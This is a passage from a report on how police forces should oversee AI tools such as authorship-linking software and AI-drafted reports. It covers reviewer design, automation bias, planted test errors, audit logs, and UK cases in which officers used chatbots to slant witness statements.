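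Courts can run into a similar contradiction. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them.

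Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the people who use a tool. After the Detroit arrest, the technology companies blamed the people who had used the match. The police chief called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

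However, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. The staff use the score when deciding which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and a technical fault had caused the system to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow these scores even though overruling them could require a supervisor's approval. Green acknowledges this result. The staff could also consult the report itself and the family's records, as well as the score.

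Investigators can collect new evidence, unlike participants in an experiment who can only reread the hotel review they are judging. A detective who doubts a link between two accounts, for example, can ask the provider to identify who registered them. Green's argument is therefore most convincing when the reviewer has only the information the tool used and no time to find out more.

Another reply is that the law often rules out letting the tool decide alone, so the practical choice is between an officer with the tool and an officer without it. Both analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people generally do better with AI than without it. Green could accept this and still object that it only justifies giving officers the advice. A force that promises the public that its officers will catch the tool's errors needs separate evidence for that claim.

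Green accepts that better design might improve oversight, for instance by asking people for their own judgement before showing them the software's. But he wants agencies to prove that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

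## Designing the review step

A force can prove that its oversight works, as Green asks, only if the review step can change the outcome and leaves enough of a record to show whether the changes were improvements.

### Who reviews

An analyst from outside the investigation should usually review a proposed link first, because a detective who already has a suspect may accept weak links to that person. The analyst will know less about the case, so the detective should add any relevant facts afterwards in a separate note.

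Experience only partly protects reviewers from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. A force should give its hardest cases to experienced analysts, but it can't assume they will resist wrong suggestions.

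An analyst should be able to reject a link without a supervisor's permission, and rejecting it should take no more paperwork than accepting it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests keeping reviewers alert and practised by moving them between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI, though both measures leave less time for the queue.

### Judging before seeing the tool's answer

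Some good evidence supports asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the system's output. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with trainee teachers at a Chinese university, who chose how to respond to 12 classroom situations. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise their answers, while another saw the recommendation first. When the recommendation was misleading, the group that judged first got 53.5% of its final answers right, against 37.3% for the other group, and copied the bad advice in full less often (25.8% against 46.8%). When the recommendation was good, the two groups did about equally well, though the study could not rule out a moderate disadvantage from judging first.

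An experiment closer to police work was less encouraging. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness testimony. A supposed AI system gave the wrong assessment in the last of three cases. In that case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the system's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

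The first group then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change it, and only 43.2% gave the right answer at that point. Few adopted the system's view. Most of the others who got it wrong chose a "medium" probability of guilt, halfway between the answer the evidence supported and the software's assessment. In a second experiment, with 260 people and clearer testimony, judging first again did not significantly improve the answers people gave after seeing the wrong assessment.

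A force should save the analyst's first judgement, made before she sees the tool's score, so that nobody can overwrite it. If she changes her mind after seeing the score, she should have to name something in the source material that justifies the change. A supervisor can then read the changed answers, where the tool had most influence. Recording a first view adds little time, because a proper review involves reading both texts anyway.

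If a linking tool shows an analyst only the pairs of texts it has matched, she knows its result before she reads them. To avoid this, the force can mix in pairs whose authorship it already knows, including some by different authors, and hide all the scores until she has decided.

### Sources and explanations

The reviewer should see both texts in full, with their dates, places, phone numbers and images, preferably on one screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, warns that people monitor a system less well when the relevant signs are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. In the TrafficVis evaluation, the program held only coded versions of the images, and the survivor who tested it told Vajiac and colleagues that seeing the pictures would have made some groups easier to label. Showing the images would help the reviewer, but it would also expose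 more people's intimate photographs, including some of children. A force might therefore let analysts open an image only when the text leaves real doubt.

Many tools also explain their results, typically by highlighting the words that influenced a match. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. Highlighting lets an analyst quickly confirm that two advertisements share a phrase, but the analyst still has to find out whether other advertisers use it.

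An explanation can point to a feature that every document shares. *CAVE* (2024) tested software that gives written reasons for deciding whether two documents have the same author. In a collection of fan fiction, every document had double quotation marks in place of apostrophes, as in *it"s*, and the software treated this as a sign of shared authorship. The people checking its reasons had read many of the documents and realised that the quotation marks were not evidence of who wrote them.

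In the Maastricht thesis, Saxena found explanations unreliable in another way for a model that identifies sellers on darknet markets, which are hidden websites that mostly trade in illegal goods. Different methods explained the model's decisions inconsistently, and the explanations were inconsistent even for similar advertisements from the same vendor. An analyst who sees "discreet" highlighted in one pair therefore can't assume that the word mattered much, or that it would matter in the next pair.

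Explanations may make reviewers more consistent. In *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024), people tried to pick which of three documents had the same author as a fourth. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.03 without explanations to 0.45 with them. But two people who follow the same misleading explanation will also agree.

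The analyst can rely more on evidence that doesn't depend on the model's explanation. She can count how many unrelated advertisers use the same phrase and check who used it first. She can also look for a shared phone number, email address or image. Vajiac and colleagues call these "hard connections" because unrelated groups of advertisements are very unlikely to share them, although people sometimes copy photographs or use the same phone.

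The layout can make these comparisons easier. In the evaluation planned in *XAM* (2025), users see a text by an unknown author, three candidates and the model's choice, then decide whether the model is right, give a reason and rate their confidence. A police version could put two similar advertisements by other people beside the proposed match, so that the analyst sees how much advertisements by different people can resemble each other. She would have more to read, but would be less likely to mistake common wording for a personal habit.

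### Uncertainty and rival explanations

The screen should show the force's test results for the tool instead of a similarity score such as 0.93, which looks like near certainty but isn't a probability. For example, it could show "22 of 100 test pairs with scores near 0.93 had the same author". The test should use a collection as large as the one police are searching.

The form also needs a "cannot determine" option. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less likely to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them more willing to withhold judgement, but still less willing than people without advice. An analyst should therefore have this option when she makes her first judgement, before she sees the software's answer.

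TrafficVis lets users record rival explanations by rating each one separately from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). For one group of advertisements, four experts gave average scores of 4.25 for a massage parlour, 3 for trafficking and 2.5 for independent sex work. The single label "massage parlour" would have hidden that they had not ruled out trafficking. Investigators reviewing a link between texts could similarly rate four explanations: one author, a shared template, copying, or an agency that writes for several people.

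A force can also require reviewers to write down why the tool might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which such prompts reduced over-reliance, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog*, however, cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of prompt failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. A force could try one short question, such as "What else would explain this resemblance?", and drop it if analysts start pasting in the same answer every time.

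### Planting known errors

People who make a mistake that nobody points out have no reason to become more careful. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising an AI agent often remained confident after missing a defect with no visible sign. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an occasional warning to staff won't have much effect.

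Airports deal with this by using software that adds pictures of items such as guns and bombs to X-ray images of real luggage, then tells the screeners how they did (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). The airport can also use the results to measure the screeners' performance.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people notice real ones. Students searched screens of letters for a T or an O, both of which were rare. In one experiment, planted targets raised the share of real ones they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, students who saw planted examples of only one letter got no better at finding the other.

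The planted errors therefore need to resemble the errors that matter. Axon explains in *Reporting Live* that its report-writing software, Draft One, has an optional feature that inserts obvious mistakes for the officer to remove. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), published by the American Civil Liberties Union, gives the example of a flying squirrel entering the scene. An officer who deletes the squirrel has probably read the draft, but may not have compared it with the recording. The check is modest, but Axon's chief executive admitted that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it".

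For a linking tool, good test pairs would include texts by two strangers who used the same template, and two texts by one author in different styles. The force should take the pairs from closed cases, disguise the details and keep them out of real case records. At 20 minutes each, ten pairs a week would take analysts more than three hours. If they judged 80 of 100 pairs correctly over ten weeks, their true accuracy rate would probably be within about eight percentage points of 80%.

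### Second readers

If two reviewers each miss 20% of false links, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of false links will get past both. In practice their mistakes are often related, because colleagues share training and assumptions. Becker and colleagues note that experiments in which two people search for rare targets have had mixed results, and that using two people may be too expensive.

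A force should therefore save second readings for decisions that could do serious harm, such as merging two networks or contacting someone because of a link. The second reader should see the same sources as the first, but not the first reader's conclusion or the tool's score. If they disagree, a third person should decide, or the link should stay marked as unresolved. Agudo and colleagues similarly propose that an outside auditor or a committee settle disagreements between people and software.

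### Corroboration before action

Even two careful readers can establish only that the texts look alike, so police need other evidence before they act. How much they need depends on what they plan to do. The thresholds below are recommendations, and national law may require more.

| Action | What police should have first |
|---|---|
| Checking their own records | A link that an analyst has accepted or marked as worth checking |
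| Contacting the person advertised | A fact from outside the texts that connects the advertisements, a second reading and a plan for the person's safety |
| Searching a home or phone | Grounds that would be sufficient without the style link, and any warrant the law requires |
| Arresting someone | Evidence about that person's own conduct that meets the legal test without the style link |

The new evidence has to be independent of the link. A second tool that compares the same two texts adds little, since a shared template could produce a false match in both tools. A detective's suspicion doesn't count either if it began when the detective saw the link. Waiting for independent evidence may leave a trafficking victim in danger. If there is a sign of immediate danger, such as a call for help, police should respond to it without waiting for the review of the link to finish.

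### When there are more flags than time

Suppose a tool raises 300 flags a week and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing every flag would take 100 hours, but the force has two analysts with 30 hours each, so they can review 180. If a manager insists that they clear all 300, each flag gets 12 minutes, and the analysts have to decide for themselves which checks to skip.

To compare the alternatives, suppose also that 90 of the 300 flags are true links and that 72 of those links are among the 180 highest-scoring flags. The table is based on the simplifying assumption that analysts recognise every true link they review.

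| Choice | Flags reviewed | True links found | Extra staff time per week | The other 120 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | 180 | 72 | None | Never appear, including 18 true links |
| Add staff | 300 | 90 | 40 hours | Analysts review them all |
| Keep a recorded backlog | 180 | 72 | A little record-keeping | Wait, marked "not reviewed" |

Raising the threshold takes the least staff time, but the force may forget that it is missing some links. Adding staff finds the other 18 links, but each takes about 2.2 hours, compared with 50 minutes for each of the first 72. The extra time would be well worth it if the links might lead to trafficked children, but perhaps not if they concern minor fraud.

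A backlog keeps unreviewed flags visible and lets police search them when new information arrives, such as a phone number from a woman asking for help. After ten weeks, though, it would contain 1,200 flags, or 400 hours of work, which would occupy both analysts for nearly seven weeks. The force needs a date after which it closes old flags, and must record them as unreviewed so that nobody later assumes they were cleared.

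A sensible plan is to start with a backlog and review a random sample of it each week. If the sample contains many true links, the force has a strong case for hiring. If it contains almost none, the force can raise the threshold with some confidence. Planted pairs and second readings also take time, so with ten planted pairs a week and a second reading for one real flag in ten, the two analysts could review only about 155 new flags a week.

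Two tools with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A force should therefore measure reviewers' hours during the trial, before it agrees a price based on expected savings.

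### Whether review uses up the time saved

One objection to a review step is that checking the software's output takes up the time the force bought it to save. This may well be true of drafting tools. Stanley cites a randomised trial in one police department in which officers using AI wrote their reports no faster than their colleagues. The digital rights group EFF (2025) describes the evidence on time savings as mixed, with some agencies reporting none and others large benefits.

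The objection is weaker for tools used to select what people read, because full review leaves most of the time saving intact. In the earlier triage example, 35 of the 100 top-ranked reports were true cases, compared with about five in a random 100. At 20 minutes a report, staff would spend just under an hour per true case found with the ranking, and 6 hours 40 minutes without it.

Automated linking saves even more time. A collection of 10,000 advertisements contains almost 50 million pairs, and comparing them by hand at two minutes a pair would take more than 1.6 million hours. But a police force should not buy a tool that is worth its price only when analysts skip the checks.

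### One link from alert to decision

In a hypothetical case, detectives are investigating a suspected trafficker whose phone number appears in an escort advertisement from Tulsa. The software links that advertisement to one from Wichita with a different number, and an analyst reviews the pair.

| What she opens | What she writes | What she may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| Both texts, and two similar ones by other advertisers, without scores | "Both misspell 'gentelmen' and put tildes round the name. Could be one writer. Confidence 50%." | That they match because the software showed them together |
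| Every advertisement in the region with that misspelling | "41 advertisements, 14 phone numbers. The oldest is eight months older than either of ours. Probably a template." | That the misspelling identifies anyone |
| Dates, map, phone numbers and images | "No shared number or image. Posted ten minutes apart in different cities." | That the two women know each other, or that one woman travelled |
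| The tool's score and the force's test results | "Score 0.93; 22 of 100 similar test pairs had one author. Template 4, copying 3, one author 2. Cannot determine." | That there is a 93% chance of one author |

The lead detective wants to visit the woman in Wichita that evening, but nothing outside the texts connects her to the case. The detective does have grounds to ask who paid for the Tulsa advertisement, because it contains the suspect's number. The detective obtains the website's payment records by court order, and they show that the same account paid for both the Tulsa and Wichita advertisements. This evidence is independent of the software because the detective would have requested the records anyway.

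A second analyst reads the texts and the payment records without seeing the first analyst's notes. He records that the advertisements have the same payer, that the author is unknown, and that there is no evidence of force or control. The supervisor approves a visit by a specialist officer and a victim advocate to offer help, but no search or arrest. The payer could be a trafficker, an agency or a friend. If the woman says that an agency places her advertisements, the officer records her account beside the link and checks it with the agency. Until then, her link to the suspect's advertisement on the network chart is labelled "shared payer", and she is not labelled a victim or an associate.

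## When AI writes summaries, reports and statements

A generated summary is harder to check than a link or a score, mainly because of what it omits. A 90-minute interview at about 150 words a minute comes to some 13,500 words, so a 500-word summary is 96% shorter. Most of the omissions are appropriate, but the officer has to find the few details that should have been kept, such as a witness adding that it was dark, and the summary doesn't show where anything was left out.

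### Errors that survive a reading

Invented details are hard to spot because a language model writes them as smoothly as true ones. *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a 2025 Carnegie Mellon University project that produced police reports with three kinds of generative tool. In one assault case, the input recorded that the victim had not gone to a medical facility but gave no reason. The software wrote that the victim had refused to go. A defence lawyer could use that refusal to argue that the injury was slight.

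Absurd errors are safer than plausible ones because officers are more likely to notice them. An officer in Utah uploaded a recording with a film playing in the background, and the software reportedly wrote that the officer had turned into a frog. If the film had been a crime drama, the software might have added a threat or a gun, which a tired officer could easily have left in.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers also asked experienced officers to correct prepared reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the errors, even one as serious as a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him. This was a university exercise, and nobody had trained the officers to edit AI-written text, so they might do better at work. But many departments don't provide that training either.

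An investigator who asks the software how it reached a statement may get more generated text rather than a record of what the software did, as Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, points out in Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026). Only someone who has checked the draft against the underlying evidence can explain where each statement came from.

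A reviewer can catch omissions by listing the main points of the interview before opening the draft, then comparing the two. The list should include any doubts the witness expressed and anything that helps the suspect. Making it uses up some of the time saved by having AI write the draft.

### What a draft does to memory

An officer who attended the incident can check a draft against their own memory much faster than anyone else could check it, but this works only if the draft hasn't already changed that memory. Milne and May warn that people absorb details they meet after an event. This applies to officers as well as witnesses, and a fluent account that appears within minutes of an arrest is an obvious source of such details. Officers often testify months or years later, after rereading their reports to refresh their memory, and by then an officer who missed an invented detail on the day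 may sincerely remember it.

A recording also can't replace the officer's account. It may show a man reaching into his jacket, but not whether the officer noticed or what the officer thought he was reaching for. The lawfulness of a search or use of force can depend on those facts. As the Federation of American Scientists notes, software that works directly from body-camera recordings gives officers no chance to record their own experience before the AI's wording influences them.

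The ACLU, an American civil liberties group that opposes AI-written police reports, thinks this contamination of memory can't be solved even in theory. That seems too strong. A department could require officers, before the software shows them anything, to dictate what they saw, in what order, and why they acted. It could then keep that note unaltered. Dictating would take some of the time the software is supposed to save, but a three-minute note would preserve the information the camera can't supply.

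Witnesses can contaminate their own evidence in a similar way. In *R v FGD*, which the Court of Appeal decided in July 2026, a complainant in a rape case had used AI to prepare for court. According to Bond Solon's *Court of Appeal warns that AI use by witnesses may amount to...*, the software produced questions challenging the complainant's account and suggested answers. The trial judge halted the case. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling but warned that such preparation can amount to coaching, which English law prohibits.

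Early recording protected the evidence in that case. Police had recorded the complainant's main account soon after the complainant reported the alleged crime, and Canadian Lawyer's *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* reports that even the judge who stopped the trial called that account "uncontaminated". Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* reports that the appeal judges also said a court might have to consider excluding evidence in an extreme case, and that complainants who use AI may face a more intrusive search of their online activity. Officers could explain this at the first interview, since few witnesses would guess that practising with a chatbot could lead to a search of their phone.

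### R v Gibson

A person can also use the software to deliberately distort evidence. On 22 September 2026, the Court of Appeal considered a victim personal statement that a police officer had produced with Microsoft's Copilot (*R v Gibson*, 2026 EWCA Crim 1302).

A victim personal statement describes to the sentencing court how a crime has affected the victim physically, emotionally, financially or in other ways. Sentencing Academy's *Victim Personal Statements* (2024) explains that harm to the victim counts at both steps of the guidelines judges use to set a sentence. The victim alone decides whether to make a statement. In the leading case, *Perkins Bennett Hall v R*, the Court of Appeal held that the statement is not an opportunity to suggest the type or level of sentence.

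On 5 January 2026 Nottingham Crown Court sentenced Jerome Gibson to 44 months in prison. He had pleaded guilty to making threats with a knife, two offences of damaging property and one of inflicting grievous bodily harm. The West Bridgford Wire reports that the grievous bodily harm offence concerned a police officer whose shoulder he dislocated in a separate incident. Gibson was also charged with controlling and coercive behaviour towards a woman, but this was not among the offences he admitted under a plea deal.

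Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, report that the officer produced the statement by uploading the transcript of the victim's interview to Copilot and asking for the "most impactful" statement possible. It was to focus on the knife offence, also feature "the abuse as a whole", and meet "the higher harm category". The officer also gave Copilot wording from the sentencing guideline and said that the goal was the highest sentence and a statement that would "make a judge or reader weep".

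The victim should describe the harm and the judge should decide how serious it was. In these instructions, the officer instead chose the category and told the software to write a statement that fit it. Asking for "the abuse as a whole" could also have brought in conduct for which Gibson was not being sentenced.

The prosecution relied on the statement at the sentencing hearing, and Gibson made this one of his grounds when he sought permission to appeal. The ground failed because the sentencing judge had recognised the statement as rhetoric and had taken from it only that Gibson wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. She had said both in her interview, so the Court of Appeal was satisfied that Copilot had not made them up. The court held that the statement had not increased the sentence.

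The court nevertheless called the officer's use of AI "deplorable". It said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, and that no such statement "should ever be relied on in a criminal case". By then the officer was off frontline duties and under investigation over this and other cases.

The outcome is only partly reassuring, because the judge noticed a statement designed to make readers weep but might have missed one produced by a milder request to make the victim's account "clear and persuasive". The victim could also have lost out, because a judge who distrusts the wording of a statement may give less weight to real suffering.

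It is also unclear how much the court meant to prohibit. The barristers Dolan and Hill conclude that the court was criticising the officer for corrupting the evidence, and that AI was merely the means. Police have long drafted statements for witnesses, sometimes after a phone call, and read them back. On this view, the statement must contain the witness's own uninfluenced account, and the witness must have read or heard it and signed it as true. If those conditions are met, software could help to organise what a witness said in an interview.

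A stricter reading is that an officer should never ask a chatbot to turn an interview into a statement, whatever the instructions. The prompt in *Gibson* was so plainly improper that the court did not need to choose between these readings. A practical argument for the stricter one is that software that tidies a frightened person's words may unintentionally change how certain or upset they sound. The law firm CMS describes a proposal for the civil courts that would similarly treat even "rephrasing" a witness's evidence as generating its content.

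### When the person misdirects the software

In *Gibson*, the human in the loop was the officer who chose the source and wrote the instructions. The officer could have rejected the result but had no reason to, because it was what they had asked for. Most ways of improving review, such as giving people more time or better explanations, work only if the reviewer wants an accurate answer rather than a longer sentence for the defendant.

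A force can make this kind of misuse harder by replacing the open chat box with a tool that has fixed instructions, such as putting the witness's own words in chronological order and adding nothing. It can test those instructions in advance, which it can't do for whatever an officer might type. Someone other than the officer should then compare the statement with the interview, and the witness should read it without pressure, knowing that they can change it or refuse to sign. Even then, a distressed person may find it difficult to correct an impressive-looking document from the police.

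Officers could always slant a statement by hand, so the problem mostly does not come from AI, although software makes slanting faster and helps someone who writes badly do it well. Software can also make slanting easier to prove. An officer who embellishes a statement by hand may leave no evidence of intent, whereas the court in *Gibson* could quote the prompt.

### The Derbyshire investigation

In June 2026 Derbyshire Police announced a criminal investigation into whether an officer had perverted the course of justice by using AI to create evidential material in several cases. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that the force had removed the officer from frontline duties and that the Crown Prosecution Service was contacting defence teams and courts about cases that might be affected.

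According to unnamed sources in Irish Legal News' *England: Police officer suspended after allegedly using AI to bias evidence in rape cases*, the detective asked a chatbot to maximise the impact of victims' statements and to write case summaries likely to persuade prosecutors to bring charges. One source said the detective had used "good-sounding words" to reach outcomes he believed were justified. Several rape convictions are under review. These are allegations. Police had arrested no one when the reports appeared in June, and Thorne wrote in August that there were still no charges. The force has not named the officer, and the published accounts of the two cases do not establish that he is the officer in *Gibson*.

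If the allegations are true, the summaries may have done more harm than the statements. An experienced judge read the statement in *Gibson* at a public hearing, but after a guilty plea a court might never compare the police summary with the interviews. Reviewing the affected cases means going back to those interviews, because a summary can be slanted even if every sentence in it is true.

### The pause in June 2026

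The Derbyshire announcement came days after news that police leaders had told several forces to stop using AI for some court work. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on 8 June that forces had begun using commercial tools to help with court statements and other criminal justice tasks. VinciWorks, a compliance training company, says in its blog post *Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements* that the tools turn interviews into statements and help prepare documents for disclosure to the defence.

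Alex Murray, who heads PoliceAI, intervened because nobody had properly assessed these uses. The instruction went only to some forces and covered only some uses, although some headlines suggested a national ban. Murray said he knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse.

He also said that technology in criminal justice must be reliable "beyond reasonable doubt". Juries apply that phrase to all the evidence in one case, but software is used across thousands of cases, so a standard for it needs to specify an acceptable error rate. If a tool introduced a serious error into one statement in 200, any given statement would very probably be sound, but a force that produced 10,000 a year would have about 50 with serious errors. Someone has to compare that with statements officers write themselves and decide whether it is acceptable.

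National training followed on 25 August. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) tells officers not to use Copilot to create, review, edit or generate material that forms part of the evidential process without specific approval. The course, whose slogan is "Use. Check. Own.", takes about ten minutes. That is enough time to learn this clear and useful rule, but not to practise finding a missing sentence in an interview.

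Despite the pause, PoliceAI still intends to introduce its case-file tool nationally in 2027. A government announcement, *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, adds that it will test software that automatically summarises digital material, aiming to use it in every force that year. The omission problem is most severe when software summarises a seized phone, because only one message among tens of thousands may help the defendant.

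### How a match that never happened reached Parliament

The College's rule on evidential material might not have prevented the West Midlands Police error described earlier, in which Copilot generated an account of disorder at a Maccabi Tel Aviv match that never took place. The force was supporting a proposed ban on the club's fans, not prosecuting anyone, so staff could reasonably have regarded the work as research.

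As the false information passed from the police dossier to planning meetings and then to MPs, each audience had more reason than the last to trust it. A reader of the dossier could assume that its writer had checked that the match took place, and an MP could assume that a senior officer had. Anyone could have found the error by looking up the clubs' past results, which included no such match.

People tend to check claims that surprise them, and a report of disorder wouldn't surprise someone already making a case for a ban. A better routine would be to require a source other than Copilot's answer for every factual claim in such a dossier, and have a second person open each source.

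Liberty reports that a parliamentary inquiry found the ban had caused "serious damage to trust" in the force. The misuse of Copilot contributed to the chief constable's decision to retire early in January 2026, according to Police Professional.

### The case for drafting reports with AI

Supporters of AI drafting point to the time police spend writing. The Federation of American Scientists cites a survey in which 62% of American officers said they spend more than two hours a day on reports, and 14% more than four. Many departments also can't fill their vacancies. Axon and its rival Truleo have claimed that AI can cut report-writing time by 80% to 90%. That would save more than an hour and a half a day for an officer who spends two hours on reports. Even a tool that saved tens of minutes a week could be worth buying.

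Consistency is another possible benefit. Officers vary in how well they write and in what they remember to include, and software can prompt every officer for the same details or check each file for missing documents. In England and Wales, NPCC leaders hope PoliceAI will bring consistent standards to all 43 forces. The policing minister has also promised that it will free "millions of hours". Checking files for missing documents is the safer use, because a person still fills any gap the software finds.

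Axon's Draft One is the best-studied drafting product. It transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses a language model to draft a report from the transcript. The officer then corrects the draft and signs it. Departments can switch on the deliberate errors described in the previous section, which officers have to remove. The Federation of American Scientists suspects that these don't help much, because they are unlike the errors AI tends to make. An officer who has learned to spot an absurd error, such as a mention of a flying squirrel, may still miss a plausible one, such as "refused transport".

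Customers have told Axon that its Draft One software performs worse with long interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents and noisy places, according to a 2024 ACLU white paper. The usual advice is to begin with minor incidents. The Federation of American Scientists suggests traffic incidents, because mistakes there do less harm than in serious arrests, but the software may make more mistakes in reports on traffic accidents. A department should measure its error rate for each type of report before deciding where to begin.

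### What the evaluations found

Independent studies have not found the promised time savings. In the trial mentioned in the previous section, a 2024 test of Draft One by Ian Adams and colleagues, officers using AI wrote no faster. In a 2025 study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, another AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. Officers have told journalists that the software saves them a lot of time, and they may be right about their own department or the kind of reports they write. They may also be misjudging it, since correcting a draft can feel quicker than writing a report from scratch even when it takes as long.

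Adams and colleagues have since studied report quality. They gave 80 police reports, 20 drafted with Draft One, to 92 American officers of sergeant's rank or above, who had approved reports for 22 years on average. The officers did not know which reports involved AI and, when asked to guess, did no better than chance. They rated each report for clarity, completeness, grammar, accuracy and usefulness.

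The AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read. Reviewers did not rate them reliably better overall, and rated them lower for accuracy. The estimated difference would move a report with a middling accuracy rating down to about the 36th percentile.

This is fairly weak evidence that Draft One makes reports less accurate. The study measured how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers, and a report can seem accurate but be wrong. Only 20 of the reports involved AI, and the p-value for accuracy was 0.038, which would not be significant after a strict correction for testing five ratings. The study is much stronger evidence against the claim that the software produces much better reports, because reviewers who didn't know which reports involved AI should have noticed a large improvement.

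The coin-flip result also means that sergeants and prosecutors can't give AI-assisted reports extra scrutiny unless someone tells them which ones they are. Prosecutors have particular reason to worry. In a memo about AI-written reports, the prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The office warned that an officer who swears that such a report is accurate "will be proven wrong", and that defence lawyers can raise the mistake whenever that officer testifies in future.

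### State laws on AI-written reports

Utah and California have passed laws specifically about police reports written with AI. The Federation of American Scientists' memo summarises the laws' main requirements and lists no other states with such laws.

| | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| Telling readers | The report must describe the role AI played | The report must disclose the use of AI |
| Main check | The author certifies having reviewed the report for accuracy | The agency keeps the AI's first draft and a record of later changes |
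| Other rules | Agencies must have a policy on which tools staff may use, and for what | Vendors may not sell information they obtain through the process |

In the case of the invented refusal of medical transport, a defence or prosecution lawyer would learn under either law that AI had helped write the report. Utah's certification gives the officer a personal reason to check the report, but an officer who had missed the error would still sign in good faith. With California's saved draft, a lawyer could see that the word "refused" came from the software and that the officer had left it in. The lawyer would still need the recording or the officer's original notes to show that it was false.

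Saved drafts can also show how carefully officers review them. If an officer regularly submits long drafts unchanged within a minute of receiving them, a supervisor has good reason to compare a few with the footage. Police in Boulder, Colorado, have tried making this comparison in a monthly audit.

Utah's requirement for a policy on tools addresses a different risk, that officers use public chatbots whether or not their department has bought anything. A judge remarked that an American immigration agent's use of ChatGPT to produce reports "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". Officers write their own instructions to a general chatbot, whereas the company writes most of them for a product like Draft One. A law that preserved only the first draft and later edits would have missed the prompt, which was the most revealing document in *Gibson*.

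## Disclosure, audit and withdrawal

A defence lawyer challenging a link or a score and an auditor looking for a pattern of errors both need to know what the software did when police used it. Running the tool again later may not reproduce the original result, because the vendor may have updated the tool and a language model can give different answers to the same input. The force therefore has to save a record each time it uses the tool.

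### What to record

The examples below come from an invented search for escort advertisements.

| What to record | Example | What it lets someone check |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Linking tool 4.2 | Whether a fault found later affected this case |
| Input | The original advertisement, with its date | Whether the software had the complete text |
| Query or prompt | "Similar advertisements, Kansas, May" | Whether the officer searched too narrowly or steered the result |
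| Full output | All 115 results, with scores | Whether police passed over stronger candidates |
| Threshold | 0.90, and who chose it | What the search left out |
| Reviewer's judgements and reasons | "Same misspelling, but 14 phone numbers use it" | Whether anyone really reviewed the link |
| Later outcome | Payment records show different payers | How often accepted links are wrong |

The defence will often care most about the full output, since it may point to someone else. A judge can use the version and input to decide whether a developer's test results apply to the software police used. An auditor needs the outcomes to calculate an error rate. Outcomes are the easiest entries to forget because they arrive months later, so the case system could ask the detective for the outcome when the case closes and again after any appeal.

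Software can fill in most of the record automatically, so the analyst mainly has to write down reasons. But Police Professional reports that more than half of the 70 tools on the Northumbria map came from commercial vendors, so the contract for such a tool should require the vendor to announce every update and to hand over readable logs, even after the contract ends.

The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but many trials begin later than that. Police should keep records that contributed to a case for as long as they keep the case file. It is harder to decide how long to keep logs of searches that led nowhere, because they contain intimate details about people who may have done nothing wrong. A force could restrict access to these logs and delete them once auditors have taken a random sample.

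### Why a lead is not yet evidence

A complete log records how police reached a lead, but it doesn't establish whether the lead is true. In the earlier example from Tulsa and Wichita, the prosecution could use the website's records to prove who paid for both advertisements, without mentioning writing style. To rely on the style match, it would need a witness who could explain the method and answer questions about its errors.

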